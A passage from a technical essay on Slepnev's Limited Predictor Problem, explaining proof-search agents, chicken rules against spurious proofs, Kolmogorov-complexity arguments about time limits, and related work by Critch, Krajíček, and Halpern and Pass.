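In step 1, the agent finds that S has no proof ruling out either action. In step 2, it finds exactly the payoffs 1,000,000 and 1,000, and in step 3 it returns 1.

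Slepnev first wrote that a wrong payoff would make S inconsistent, but a reader corrected him. An inconsistent system proves both a statement and its negation. If S proves A()≠1 and the agent then returns 1, S has proved a false statement, but it needn't also prove A()=1. The argument therefore relies on S being sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, which is a stronger assumption than consistency. Soundness is a mild assumption for Peano arithmetic, since its axioms are elementary facts about whole numbers.

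S can't prove Lemma 2. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that S fails to prove some particular statement would also show that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, S can't prove its own consistency. Verifying that the agent one-boxes requires a stronger system, such as standard set theory.

The agent needs this limitation to work. If S could prove A()=1, it could also prove A()≠2, and the chicken rule would make the agent return 2. We can know that the agent one-boxes because we can assume that S is sound, which S cannot assume about itself.

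### The oracle agent wins the LPP

In the LPP, Lemma 1 no longer follows from the text of U alone, because a proof in S of the payoff for one-boxing also requires a bound on the agent's running time. Such a bound is easy to prove for the oracle agent, because the oracle does all the difficult work and answers instantly, so the agent only spends time preparing questions and comparing answers. Slepnev assumes that the predictor can run the agent's code step by step, including its calls to the oracle.

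Slepnev gave no figures, but a rough count shows how the bound arises. Suppose the agent considers every whole number of dollars from 0 to 1,001,000 as a possible payoff. It asks at most two questions in step 1 and at most 1,001,001 for each of the two actions in step 2, for a total of 2,002,004. If preparing each question and handling the answer takes at most 10,000 steps, the agent stops within about 20 billion steps.

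The exact bound, B, holds whatever the oracle answers, even if the agent gives up in step 2. S can therefore prove that the agent stops within B steps without first proving what the oracle answers or which action the agent will take. This matters because S can't prove which action the agent will take.

If N is greater than B, S can prove that the predictor's simulation finishes. The simulation receives the same answers from the oracle as the player, so S can also prove that the prediction equals A(), which implies "if A()=1 then U()=1000000". This is the intended proof for one-boxing in the LPP. Lemma 1 holds again, Lemma 2 follows as before, and the agent one-boxes and gets the million. The proof may have billions of lines without delaying the agent, because the oracle takes only one step to report that it exists.

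The same reasoning covers the variants, although Slepnev's post doesn't work through them. If somebody swaps the actions, S proves the swapped payoffs and the agent returns 2. If the predictor's copy has extra comments, S proves that the copy runs exactly as the agent does. If the copy counts past N before it calls A, S proves that one-boxing pays nothing, and the agent takes both boxes.

If N is smaller than B, S may be unable to prove whether the agent will finish in time. S may then have no payoff statement for one-boxing, and the agent would give up in step 2. A lower bound on N excludes these cases, so the oracle agent is the kind of solution Slepnev was looking for, except that no one could write it as a program.

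### A computable agent without a fixed limit

A few hours before he posted the LPP, Slepnev published an agent that needs neither an oracle nor a limit chosen in advance, with part of the credit going to Nesov. It applies the chicken rule after the search for payoffs instead of before, and only to proofs up to a certain length:

1. Search for proofs of payoff statements until there is at least one for each action.
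2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found in step 1. Search all proofs shorter than f(L) for a proof of A()≠a for some action a, where f is a fast-growing function such as 10^L. If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest payoff found in step 1.

The agent thus sets the limit for its second search based on the length of the longest proof its first search found. In the $5-or-$10 world, suppose step 1 produces the intended proofs, which give 5 for action 1 and 10 for action 2, and the longer one has 400 symbols. The agent then looks through all proofs shorter than 10^400 symbols for one that rules out either action. It finds none, returns 2 and gets $10.

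To see why step 1 produces the intended proofs, suppose it instead produced a spurious proof of "if A()=2 then U()=0". L is at least the length of this proof. A proof has to contain the statement it proves, which includes the source of U, so L is probably greater than the length of that source. In such a simple world, the intended proof of "if A()=2 then U()=10" is far shorter than 10^L symbols. Because the two proofs give U() different values, combining them proves A()≠2, also in fewer than 10^L symbols. The agent would find this combined proof in step 2 and return 2, so S would have proved a falsehood. If S is sound, the agent therefore never finds the spurious proof in step 1.

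The agent returns 2, so "A()≠1" is true, and S, unlike the oracle agent's system, can prove it. A complete record of the agent's run is a proof. But the run includes checking every string shorter than 10^L, so the record is much longer than 10^L, and the agent never reaches it. If a proof of A()≠1 existed below the limit, the agent would find it and return 1, and again S would have proved something false.

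Nesov pointed out that the agent does more than compare the lengths of proofs. It accepts the first payoff it finds for an action, and step 2 ensures that any proof of a different payoff is far longer. When a reader asked whether f(L)=L+1 would be enough, Slepnev thought it should work in practice, but a faster-growing function makes the agent easier to analyse. In the argument above, for example, the joined proof of A()≠2 is longer than L, and a search limited to length L+1 could miss it.

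The protection fails if the intended proof is longer than 10^L, where L is the length of a spurious one. A very long computation in one branch of U might make the intended proof that long. Slepnev thought that somebody could probably construct a decision problem that exploits this failure, although he hadn't found one.

How U is written matters for the same reason. A rewritten U may return the same number but need a much longer intended proof, and the agent may then fail. Slepnev accepted this because U has no input, so any two world programs that return the same number are equivalent, and he didn't want to count them all as the same decision problem.

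The agent is an ordinary program, but extremely slow. With an alphabet of only two symbols, there are 2^n strings of length n, so step 2 has to go through roughly 2^(10^L) strings. Even if L were 3, which is too small for any real proof, step 2 would go through more than 10^300 strings. The ordinary Newcomb program waits as long as the agent takes. But in the LPP, the agent has to complete both searches within N steps to get the million, and for most values of N even the search for payoffs takes too long.

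## Why exhaustive proof search fails for most time limits

An exhaustive search reaches a proof only after checking every shorter string. Slepnev noticed that a proof about U has to contain a definition of N, and for most N the definition alone makes the proof too long to find within N steps.

His argument assumes that N is large and *algorithmically random*, meaning that no description of N is much shorter than N written in binary. Lengths are in bits, and logarithms are base 2.

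1. The predictor uses N, so the source of U has to define it. Since N is random, the definition takes about log N bits, and the rest of the source makes U longer than that.
2. A proof about U has to quote the source of U, so every such proof is also longer than log N bits.
3. There are about N strings of up to log N bits. The search checks all of them before it reaches any proof about U. Each check takes at least one step, so the search takes more than N steps.
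4. The predictor stops its simulation after N steps, while the agent is still searching. The prediction is therefore two-boxing, and the second box stays empty.

For example, the number 1,000 has ten binary digits, and there are 1,023 binary strings with fewer than ten. If N is 1,000, the agent runs out of time before it has tried every string shorter than N written in binary. After that it can get at most $1,000, whatever it concludes, while `return 1` would have won $1,000,000.

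### How many numbers have short descriptions

*Kolmogorov complexity* is the standard measure of how far one can shorten a description. Trevisan and Williams (2012), in *Notes on Kolmogorov Complexity*, define the complexity of a string as the smallest combined length of a program and an input that make the program print the string. They compare such a pair to a self-extracting compressed file. A number whose binary form is a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but a number whose bits come from a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

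That claim follows from counting. A number with exactly n binary digits begins with a 1, and each of the other digits can be 0 or 1, so there are 2^(n−1) such numbers. The number of descriptions shorter than n−c bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−c−1) = 2^(n−c) − 1.

Fewer than 2^(n−c) descriptions are shorter than n−c bits, and each describes at most one number. There are 2^(n−1) n-bit numbers, so the share with such a description is below 2^(n−c) / 2^(n−1) = 2^(1−c). The share is below 1 in 512 for c = 10 and below 1 in 524,288 for c = 20.

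Trevisan and Williams count strings instead of numbers. Strings may begin with zeros, so there are twice as many and the share is below 2^(−c). In their example, a random 128-bit string has less than a one-in-a-million chance of having a complexity below 108 bits. The bound is close to the true figure. Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin note in *How Many Strings Are Easy to Predict?* that the number of n-bit strings compressible by m bits is of the order of 2^(n−m), so compressible numbers are rare but exist at every length.

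Tossing coins is an easy way to produce a random N, but nobody can prove that a particular large N is random. Trevisan and Williams show this with a program that does an exhaustive proof search of its own. Given a number k, the program looks for a proof that some string has a complexity of at least k, and prints the first such string it finds. The program and k together describe the printed string, and they take only about log k + d bits, where d is a constant. If k is larger than log k + d, the string has a description shorter than k bits, so the proved statement is false. A sound system therefore has no such proof for any large k.

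Slepnev's argument works even if N isn't random, because the length of U's source as written is enough to show that the search will fail. If U defines N as a 1 followed by a million zeros, all typed out, the search fails just as it would for a random number, because every proof about U has to quote the zeros. If N is random, rewriting its definition can't prevent the failure.

### A time limit of 64 bits

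If N has 64 binary digits, it lies between 2^63 (about 9.2 × 10^18) and 2^64 − 1 (about 1.8 × 10^19). A computer that takes a billion steps per second would need between 292 and 585 years to reach that limit.

There are 2^64 − 1 strings shorter than 64 bits, and N is no larger than that. So if the shortest proof about U has 64 bits or more, the search is too slow. To finish in time, the agent needs a proof shorter than 64 bits that contains a definition of N along with everything else. Even if everything else took only 20 bits, or two and a half ordinary characters, the definition of N would have to be shorter than 44 bits. Fewer than one in 524,288 of the 64-bit numbers have a definition that short.

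This calculation leaves out how a string's complexity depends on the language used to describe it. Changing the language changes every string's complexity by at most a constant, but for short strings that constant can affect the complexity more than the string does. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* (Buhrman, Jiang and colleagues, 1998) constructs one language in which many strings have a complexity at least 100 bits above their length, and another in which no string's complexity exceeds its length by more than one bit. Saying that a 64-bit number has a complexity of 64 bits therefore means little without naming the language.

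Slepnev's argument doesn't need the constant, because the source of U already describes N, the number it passes to `simulate`. Each source defines at most one N, and fewer than 2^m sources are shorter than m bits, so the counting argument applies directly to the sources.

In practice the search fails for every 64-bit N, random or not. The first line of U alone, `def U():`, takes 64 bits at eight bits per character. Trying only the 95 printable characters of an English keyboard instead of every string of bits would help a little, but there are about 6 × 10^19 strings of ten such characters, more than three times the largest 64-bit number. Checking a trillion strings in every step would gain the agent only 40 bits, or five characters.

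### Why a larger N does not help

For a 64-bit N, the fixed text of U is enough to make the search fail. This text might matter less as N grows. Without its comments, the basic LPP has about 200 characters, or about 1,600 bits, not counting the source of A or of `simulate`. That is small compared with the length of an N that has a million binary digits.

A proof that quotes 1,600 bits of fixed text and the n binary digits of N has at least n + 1,600 bits. The search tries every combination of bits, so it goes through more than 2^(n+1599) strings, while N is less than 2^n. The agent is therefore too slow by a factor of at least 2^1599, whatever n is. An extra digit roughly doubles N, but it also makes every proof about U one bit longer, which doubles the number of strings to check.

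The agent can finish in time only if N has a definition at least 1,600 bits shorter than its binary digits. By the counting argument, the share of n-bit numbers with such a definition is below 2^(−1598) for every n. The search is therefore too slow for almost all time limits of any given size. Since there is no bound N₀ above which the agent always succeeds, it does not solve the LPP.

### Time limits with short definitions

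One reader questioned Slepnev's claim that U must be longer than log N, offering N = 3^^^3 as a counterexample. In this notation, 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody could write out its digits, but the expression has only five characters, and a few lines of code can define the operation.

Buhrman and colleagues give a similar example with towers of twos. A tower of five twos equals 2^65,536, which has 65,537 binary digits. Describing a tower of k twos takes at most a fixed number of bits more than describing k.

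Slepnev had assumed a random N, so the reader's example of 3^^^3, which is not random, doesn't refute the argument. It does show that the argument needs this assumption. If N is far larger than the number of strings the agent has to check, the search can finish in time, and Slepnev designed another agent for such cases.

Large time limits with short definitions are still exceptions. *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (Milovanov, 2026) includes the bound that at most 2^(k+1) strings have a complexity of k or less. For example, definitions of up to 1,000 bits cover at most 2^1001 numbers, so almost no million-digit number has a definition that short.

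### An agent written for the form of the LPP

The random-N argument doesn't show that no agent can win. `return 1` wins the basic LPP for random and non-random N alike, and an agent written only for the LPP's form, like the one mentioned earlier, can also handle the variant with swapped actions. Suppose it contains a pattern for the text of U, with gaps for N and for the number that stands for one-boxing. It works as follows:

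1. Delete the comments from U and compare the rest with the pattern.
2. Check that the program in the simulation and the program that plays are both the agent itself, apart from comments.
3. Read N. If N is larger than the number of steps that the agent needs, return the number for one-boxing. Otherwise, return the number for two-boxing.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 steps for every character it reads, and that U and the agent's source total 5,000 characters, excluding N. A 64-bit N adds 20 decimal digits, so the agent stops after about five million steps and has more than 10^18 steps left. If N has a million decimal digits, the agent needs about a billion steps. It wins for every N above about five million, because each further digit multiplies the time limit by ten but adds only 1,000 steps of reading.

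The exhaustive search is slow because the agent guesses the digits of N, trying every combination until one of its strings quotes U correctly. The agent could instead read the digits from U's source.

However, the pattern contains reasoning that the programmer did in advance. If a copy in the predictor counts to 5,000 before it calls the agent, the text no longer matches the pattern, and the agent can't conclude anything about U. The programmer could add an exhaustive search for these cases. The combined agent would win the standard LPPs and otherwise do what the general agent does, after a short delay. It would get more money in total, but whether it would be a better reasoner is debatable.

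Researchers who study automated proof have the same difficulty. Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, asks whether there is a best way to search for proofs in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". He considers a series of formulas expressing that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. These formulas are hard to prove in a simple proof system called resolution, but a program can quickly write down proofs of them in a stronger system for every n. Any program that searches for resolution proofs can be changed so that it first checks whether a formula belongs to the pigeonhole series and, if it does, prints the ready-made proof. The new program beats the old one on running time, but Krajíček finds it wrong to call it better, since the change only makes it remember one type of formula.

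He would like to compare programs only on formulas where they do something non-trivial, but no formula by itself gives a reason to exclude it. The pigeonhole formula for n = 50 looks suspicious only because it belongs to an infinite series with a uniform definition. He and others have proposed comparisons that exclude such series, but he considers these comparisons unintuitive. Likewise, an LPP with N = 1000 is an ordinary decision problem by itself, and the programmer has memorised the series with N as its parameter. Requiring one agent to handle many similar problems in the LPP counts against the pattern only if the family contains problems that the pattern misses.

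### Limits on proof length and limits on time

The FairBots described earlier also search for proofs under a limit, in their case k characters, and they succeed for every large enough k, random or not. FairBot's source has to contain k, just as U has to contain N, so an agent with the parameter k is longer than log k. Critch uses this fact in his proof.

Critch's theorem is a version of Löb's theorem with a length limit. He replaces the single statement in the original with a statement p(k) about a number k, and replaces "provable" with "provable in at most f(k) characters". Suppose the system proves, for all k at once, that if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Then, by the theorem, the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

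The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough to allow the proofs the argument needs. A proof about k has to write k at least once, which takes about log k symbols, and the argument combines several such proofs. It also uses proofs that other proofs exist, which may be longer than the originals. Critch thinks it is reasonable to expect them to be longer by at most a constant factor in practical systems. In that case, f(k) only has to outgrow every fixed multiple of log k. FairBot's limit of k easily meets this condition.

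The time limit in the LPP is much stricter, as a limit of 10^100 shows:

| | FairBot with k = 10^100 | Exhaustive search with N = 10^100 |
|---|---|---|
| What the number limits | Characters in a proof | Steps of the agent |
| Binary digits needed to write it | 333 | 333 |
| How far the search gets | All proofs of up to 10^100 characters | Not all strings of 332 bits |

FairBot has room to write k an enormous number of times. In N steps, an exhaustive search can only get through strings of about log N bits, which is about the length needed to write N once. In Critch's terms, f(N) would be about log N, but his theorem requires f to grow faster than any multiple of log N, so it doesn't apply to an exhaustive search in the LPP.

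FairBot avoids the problem because Critch limits the length of proofs, not the time it takes to find them. Even with a two-symbol alphabet, FairBot would need up to about 2^k steps to check all strings of k symbols. If each player could run for only k steps, the FairBots would face the same problem as the agent in the LPP.

### One proof for every large N

Critch's proofs begin with "for all k", and the same idea could help in the LPP. If N appears in U as a string of digits, LPPs with different time limits differ only in those digits. Let U_x be the world program with time limit x, and let A(x) be the agent's answer when it faces U_x. A person who wanted to know the payoff for one-boxing would prove it for all large time limits at once: "for every x above m, if A(x)=1 then U_x()=1000000", where m is some fixed bound. This statement contains the text of U with a variable in place of N, so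 the length of its proof doesn't depend on N.

An agent that searches for a proof about its own N has to guess the digits of N again, so Slepnev's argument applies. Critch calculates that if a statement about all k has a proof of p characters, then each single case has a proof of at most C + 2p + log k characters, where C is a constant. The log k term accounts for the characters needed to write k.

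The agent would have to search for the general proof instead, then read N in U and check that N is above m. Suppose the search takes T steps. T may be extremely large, but it doesn't depend on N, and reading N adds a number of steps roughly proportional to log N. The total is therefore below N for all large enough N.

A simpler way to shorten the proofs is to name the source of U, so that they can refer to it with one symbol. For this reason, Critch's formal system lets a proof define a short name for a long number and use the name from then on. But the definition still contains the number once, which is enough for Slepnev's argument. A name saves time only if the agent writes the definition by copying U and searches only for the rest of the proof. Even then, the proof has to show that N is large enough, and if it does so digit by digit, the search still has to find all the digits. To avoid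 this, the agent would also have to do routine calculations, such as counting the digits of N, and supply the results as finished lines of the proof.

Slepnev's post discusses neither idea, and there seems to be no published answer for the LPP. Krajíček's results suggest how one might combine the two ideas.

### Copying the digits instead of guessing them

Krajíček measures how hard a proof is to find by the information it contains beyond the formula it proves. Each program that takes the formula as input and prints a proof of it has a score, which is the program's length in bits plus the logarithm of its running time. The lowest score is the formula's *information efficiency*, written i. Krajíček proves that any search for proofs of the formula takes at least about 2^i steps. He also gives a search that takes at most 2^(O(i)) steps, where O(i) means at most a constant multiple of i. This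 search goes through the possible scores in increasing order, tries every program and running time with each score, and checks whatever the programs print.

He uses the measure mainly to study short proofs that are hard to find. The proof an agent needs in the LPP could instead be long but easy to find. It contains all the digits of N, but a program that prints it can copy them from its input, so the program needn't get longer as N grows.

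The following agent uses this idea. It is a sketch, and several of its steps remain unproved.

1. Measure the length of U's source in bits, and set a budget of 2^5000 × length³ steps for the whole run.
2. Within the budget, try short programs that take the source of U as input and print a payoff statement with a proof. Check each proof.
3. Return the action with the highest payoff found. If some action has no payoff statement when the budget runs out, return a default action.

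Suppose N has 90,000 binary digits and the rest of U has 10,000 bits. An exhaustive search would try more than 2^99,999 strings, which is far more than N, since N is less than 2^90,000. The new agent's budget is 2^5000 × 100,000³, or about 2^5050 steps, which is far less than N.

The agent stops within its budget no matter what the programs print. So, as with the oracle agent, the formal system can prove that the simulation finishes before deriving what the agent will decide. The rest of the intended proof is unchanged.

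The agent also has to find this proof within the budget. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits can print it in ten billion steps. There are fewer than 2^1001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so running each of them for ten billion steps takes less than 2^1035 steps. Checking the printed proofs would take more steps, but the budget is far larger than the total. For a larger N, the proof takes longer to print, but only because there are more digits to copy and compare.

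Nobody has written the 1,000-bit program, so its length and running time are guesses. It has to print a proof about an agent whose source contains the budget. That shouldn't make the program much longer, because 2^5000 can be written in a few symbols, but someone would have to write the program to confirm this. Another gap is that Krajíček's theorems are about propositional logic, while the agent needs proofs about programs in a system such as Peano arithmetic. His search relies on running programs and checking proofs quickly, which is also possible in Peano arithmetic, but his paper doesn't extend the theorems to that setting.

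Spurious proofs are a more serious gap. Slepnev's computable agent guards against them with a chicken rule that checks every string up to a great length, so copying that rule would bring back the exhaustive search. The new agent could instead use short programs to look for proofs that it won't take some action. If one program prints a spurious proof and another prints the intended proof, a program that runs both and joins the results is not much longer than the two together. A larger budget for this second search might therefore be enough to exclude spurious proofs, but this still needs to be proved for every problem in the family.

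The budget also limits which variants the agent can handle. Extra comments cause little trouble, because a program can copy or skip them and the budget grows only as the cube of U's length. But if the predictor's copy of the agent works by a different method, the proof that the two are equivalent may be so complicated that every program that prints it is too long to find. The agent would then return its default action, even if N were large enough for a slower search.

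## An agent that reasons about its own running time

In his own repair, Slepnev keeps the exhaustive search but does not try to solve the problem for most values of N. He designed the agent for time limits that are enormous but have short definitions, such as 3^^^3. Unlike his earlier computable agent, this one tries to prove statements that mention its own running time.

Let runtime(A) be the total number of steps that A takes before it returns its action. The new payoff statements have the form "if A()=a and runtime(A)<g(L), then U()=u". Here L is the length of the proofs the agent has searched so far, and g(L) is an upper bound on how long the agent can run if its search ends at length L. The steps below are a reconstruction from Slepnev's description of the algorithm and his exchanges with readers, so his version may differ in detail. The agent starts with L = 1.

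1. Search all proofs of up to L symbols for statements of the form "if A()=a and runtime(A)<g(L), then U()=u". If some action has no such statement, increase L by one and repeat this step.
2. Search all proofs shorter than f(L) for a statement of the form "if runtime(A)<g(L), then A()≠a", where f is a fast-growing function such as 10^L. If there is one, return a.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest u found in step 1.

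### What g(L) bounds

The programmer can work out g by counting strings. With a two-symbol alphabet and f(L) = 10^L, step 2 checks fewer than 2^(10^L) strings. If checking a string of n symbols takes at most n³ steps, step 2 takes at most 2^(10^L) × 10^(3L) steps, and step 1 adds little. For L = 3, this bound is about 10^310, well below the 10^1000 steps allowed by g(L) = 10^(10^L), so that g is safe. Slepnev says only that g is doubly exponential for this f, and 10^(10^L) is the simplest choice that fits.

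This count doesn't depend on which proofs the agent finds or which action it returns. The agent's source has to contain g, so g must bound the running time of a program that contains g. This isn't a problem, because the agent never calculates g(L). It only writes the expression into the statements it looks for, and "10^(10^1000)" takes twelve characters, although the number has more than 10^1000 digits.

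In the LPP, the intended proof for one-boxing is now short:

1. Suppose that A()=1 and runtime(A)<g(L).
2. By the definitions of g and N, g(L) is less than N.
3. The simulation therefore finishes in time, and the prediction is 1.
4. The second box holds $1,000,000 and the player takes only that box, so U returns 1,000,000.

Proving an ordinary payoff statement for one-boxing requires proving that the agent stops within N steps. Here a bound on the agent's running time is one of the statement's conditions, so the proof only has to compare g(L) with N. If step 1 ends at L = 1,000 and the agent then returns 1, "A()=1" is true, and "runtime(A)<g(1000)" is true because of how the programmer chose g. Both conditions hold, so U returns 1,000,000. Two-boxing pays $1,000 however long the agent runs, so its payoff statement follows from the text of U, as before.

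Step 2 protects against spurious proofs as it did in the earlier agent. If step 1 produced a proof that one-boxing pays nothing under these conditions, combining it with the intended proof would give "if runtime(A)<g(L), then A()≠1". If this combined proof were shorter than 10^L, the agent would find it and return 1 in fewer than g(L) steps, so S would have proved a falsehood. Step 2 must also include the running-time condition, because the two payoff statements contradict each other only for an agent that finishes within g(L) steps.

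Slepnev concludes that if the intended proof has L symbols, the agent wins whenever N exceeds g(L). The variants need only small changes to that proof. With the actions swapped, the agent proves that action 2 yields the higher payoff. If the predictor's copy counts to 5,000 before it calls the agent, the proof has to show that g(L) plus the counting time is less than N, which is barely stricter when N is this large. If the machine takes a hundred steps for each ordinary one, N has to exceed 100 × g(L).

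Slepnev doesn't discuss what the agent does if N is too small. It would probably still collect the $1,000. The intended proof is unavailable, so the search continues past step N, and the second box is empty from then on. A proof that traces each of the agent's first N steps can show that the simulation ran out of time, so one-boxing pays nothing. Such a proof is very long. A commenter on *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* points out that it has to include the contents of the machine's tape, and expects its length to grow as some power of the number of steps. But the player's run has no time limit, so the agent can eventually reach the proof and then take both boxes.

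### How large N has to be

If the intended proof has 1,000 symbols, N has to exceed 10^(10^1000). No physical computer could count that far, so this is a result about ideal machines. The proof also has to include the definition of N, and a longer definition makes L larger and g(L) vastly larger.

The table compares four ways of defining N. It assumes that the intended proof has 1,000 + d symbols, where d is the number of digits the programmer typed. A real proof would be longer and would probably repeat the digits, but that would change only where success begins.

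| Definition of N | Is N larger than g(L)? |
|---|---|
| d digits, typed out in full | Never: N is below 10^d |
| 10^m, where m has d digits | Never: N is below 10^(10^d) |
| 10^(10^m), where m has d digits | If m is larger than 1,000 + d, for example m = 2,000 |
| 10^(10^(10^m)), where m has d digits | If 10^m is larger than 1,000 + d, for example m = 4 |

In every row, g(L) is 10^(10^(1000+d)). Writing N as a power, as in the second row, is not enough to reach g(L). A number m with d digits is below 10^d, so 10^m is below 10^(10^d), which is less than g(L).

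Slepnev says the agent succeeds if U defines N using triple exponentials or some more compact notation. The third row's 10^(10^m) is triply exponential in the number of digits in m, because the largest possible m grows exponentially with its number of digits and the formula adds two more exponentials.

The agent can succeed on very few time limits. To succeed on a time limit N up to 10^(10^1000), the intended proof, including its definition of N, has to be shorter than 1,000 symbols. In a two-symbol alphabet, there are fewer than 2^1000 such definitions, or about 10^301. So the agent can succeed on at most about 10^301 of these 10^(10^1000) time limits. It still solves infinitely many LPPs, because there are arbitrarily large numbers with short definitions. But it also fails for infinitely many N, so there is no N₀ above which it always succeeds.

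N has to be so large mostly because of the chicken rule. With f(L) = 10L instead of 10^L, step 2 would check fewer than 2^(10L) strings, and g(L) = 10^(10L) would be a safe bound for any L long enough to matter. Under the assumptions of the table, the agent would then succeed with N = 10^20,000, because L is 1,005 and g(L) is 10^10,050. However, this version gives weaker protection against spurious proofs. The joined proof has to fit within ten times the length of the spurious one, so the check would miss an intended proof more than about nine times as long as the spurious one. This version also fails when N is random, because step 1 is still an exhaustive search.

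### Whether the agent needs the condition

A reader asked Slepnev why the condition on running time helps. The reader argued that any proof of the plain statement "if A()=a then U()=u" would have to bound the running time anyway, so writing the bound into the statement should make no difference.

Slepnev replied that the question was whether the agent would find any proof of the plain statement. The LPP's setup makes it easier to prove "if A()=a and runtime(A)<N, then U()=u". He said the reader might be right and called the matter "a little tricky".

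The reader then claimed that each statement implies the other, and that in almost all cases the step between them would be short enough for the agent to prove. The plain statement trivially implies the conditional one, because adding a condition only weakens a statement. Slepnev asked for a short proof in the other direction, for an agent that doesn't mention its running time. The reader suggested that the agent could bound its running time by the length of the proofs it searches. But to use that bound, the agent would have to know that its search succeeds by a certain length, and proving a statement X is different from proving "the agent proves X". The reader conceded that a short proof was not obvious, though neither of them showed that none exists.

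A theorem from four years later suggests that the plain agent may succeed after all. The argument below is only a sketch and is not part of the exchange between Slepnev and the reader. It uses a series of LPPs numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where problem k has the time limit 10^(10^(k+1)). Let p(k) be the plain statement that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 in problem k.

1. Suppose that p(k) has a proof of at most k symbols.
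2. The payoff for two-boxing has a short proof too, so the plain agent's first search ends by length k.
3. The agent's whole run then takes fewer than 10^(10^k) steps, which is less than the time limit.
4. The predictor's simulation therefore finishes, the prediction is correct, and p(k) is true.

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem requires a premise of this kind. If S can carry out these four steps for all large k at once, the theorem implies that S proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Since one general proof covers all these cases, the proof for a single large k is much shorter than k, and the plain agent finds it in time.

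If the sketch holds up, the reader was right that the plain agent can win some of these problems, though the proof isn't obvious, as Slepnev said. The explicit condition would still be useful because it replaces a self-referential argument with a comparison of two numbers and makes it much easier to tell for which N the agent succeeds.

### Choosing how long to run

Slepnev drew a more general idea from the algorithm. Updateless decision theory was designed for *decision-determined* problems, in which utility depends only on the action the agent returns. But an agent can make other statements about itself true, just as it makes "A()=a" true by returning a. A program could work out how utility depends on both its action and its running time, choose the best combination, and then keep running until the chosen time.

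To do this, the program has to work out how many steps it has already taken. Slepnev sees this as an extension of quining, with the programmer writing the program carefully enough that it reasons correctly about its own running time. He thought the method would also work for memory use and other properties of programs, and that a clever enough program could decide to waste time or run for an even number of steps.

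The LPP requires less than this. Slepnev placed it in a class of *LPP-like problems*, in which utility depends only on the agent's action and running time, and returning the same action earlier never lowers utility. In the LPP, a one-boxer who finishes sooner may gain $1,000,000 and can't lose anything, while a two-boxer gets $1,000 at any speed. Newcomb's original problem and all other decision-determined problems also belong to the class, because running time doesn't affect utility in them.

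Slepnev's agent has only an upper bound on its running time, which is the useful kind of bound in an LPP-like problem because finishing earlier never lowers the payoff. The agent may still need a small change for some problems in the class. Suppose a world pays $100 for action 1 if the agent finishes within N steps, $50 if it finishes within 2N steps, and nothing after that, while action 2 always pays $20. If g(L) lies between N and 2N, the bound alone doesn't show whether action 1 pays $100 or $50, so the proof used for the LPP no longer gives a single payoff. An agent that looked for lower bounds on its payoff, such as "U() is at least 50", could still choose action 1.

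The following problem is outside the class:

```
def U():
    # Pay only for an even number of steps.
    return 100 if runtime(A) % 2 == 0 else 0
```

An agent that returns an action after 400 steps gets $100, but one that returns the same action after 399 steps gets nothing. An upper bound on the running time doesn't help, because it doesn't determine whether the running time is even or odd. The agent would have to search for statements such as "if A()=1 and runtime(A) is even, then U()=100", count its steps, including those spent counting, and take an extra step if the total would otherwise be odd.

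Spurious proofs can mislead such an agent about running times as well as actions. If the agent stops after an even number of steps, then "if runtime(A) is odd, then U()=1000" is true simply because its condition is false. A chicken rule for this agent would have to cover every combination of action and running time that it considers. Slepnev didn't write out such an agent, since the LPP doesn't require one.

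### Decision theory with costly computation

Separately from this work on proofs, economists and computer scientists have studied how to make decisions when thinking itself uses time and other resources. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1952 that a worse method may be preferable if the better one takes too much computation. Halpern and Pass (2011), in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, turned this idea into a general decision theory. In their theory, the decision maker chooses a Turing machine (an idealised computer program), which then determines the action. Utility depends on the state of the world and on the machine's input, action and *complexity*, a number that can represent running time, memory use or program size. The best machine is the one with the highest expected utility.

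One of their examples has a deadline like the LPP's. The decision maker is given a whole number below 2^40 and asked whether it is prime. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but a machine that takes more than 2^20 steps (about a million) loses 10, so a correct answer that comes too late is worth nothing. If the decision maker is sure that a machine answers correctly but gives it only a 2/3 chance of meeting the deadline, using it is worth 2/3 × 10, or about 6.7, which is better than passing.

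The LPP fits into the same framework. If c is the machine's running time, action 1 is worth 1,000,000 when c is at most N and nothing when c is larger, while action 2 is always worth 1,000. If a decision maker is sure that a machine would eventually one-box, and assigns probability q to it doing so within time N, they should prefer it to a machine that two-boxes immediately when q is above 0.001. The decision maker chooses the program that the predictor will simulate, so Newcomb's dilemma about whether a later action can influence an earlier prediction does not arise in this version.

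Halpern and Pass also use a condition that corresponds to Slepnev's class. They call a decision problem *monotone in complexity* if, for the same input and action, greater complexity never brings more utility. When complexity is measured by running time, returning the same action earlier never lowers utility. They need this condition for a cryptographic theorem that compares the value of a conversation with the value of a faster computer.

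The two approaches differ in who does the difficult reasoning. In *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014), which covers games with several players, running a machine reduces a player's utility, but choosing the machine does not. The model assumes that players already know which machine is best, from experience or theoretical analysis. In the LPP, finding the best action is most of the work, and the agent has to do it before the predictor's time runs out. If the computation needed to choose a machine didn't count, the programmer could simply choose `return 1`.

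Halpern and Pass noticed the same problem in their own example. If the decision maker knows the number before choosing a machine, the best machine immediately outputs the correct answer, "prime" or "not prime". If the decision maker has to choose first, there may be no fast machine that does well on every input. Slepnev's variant family has the same effect on the LPP, since the agent has to handle problems that its programmer hasn't seen. But the framework ranks machines by their results, not by how general their reasoning is, so it would still favour the agent that matches patterns in the text of U as long as most of the likely inputs fit its pattern.

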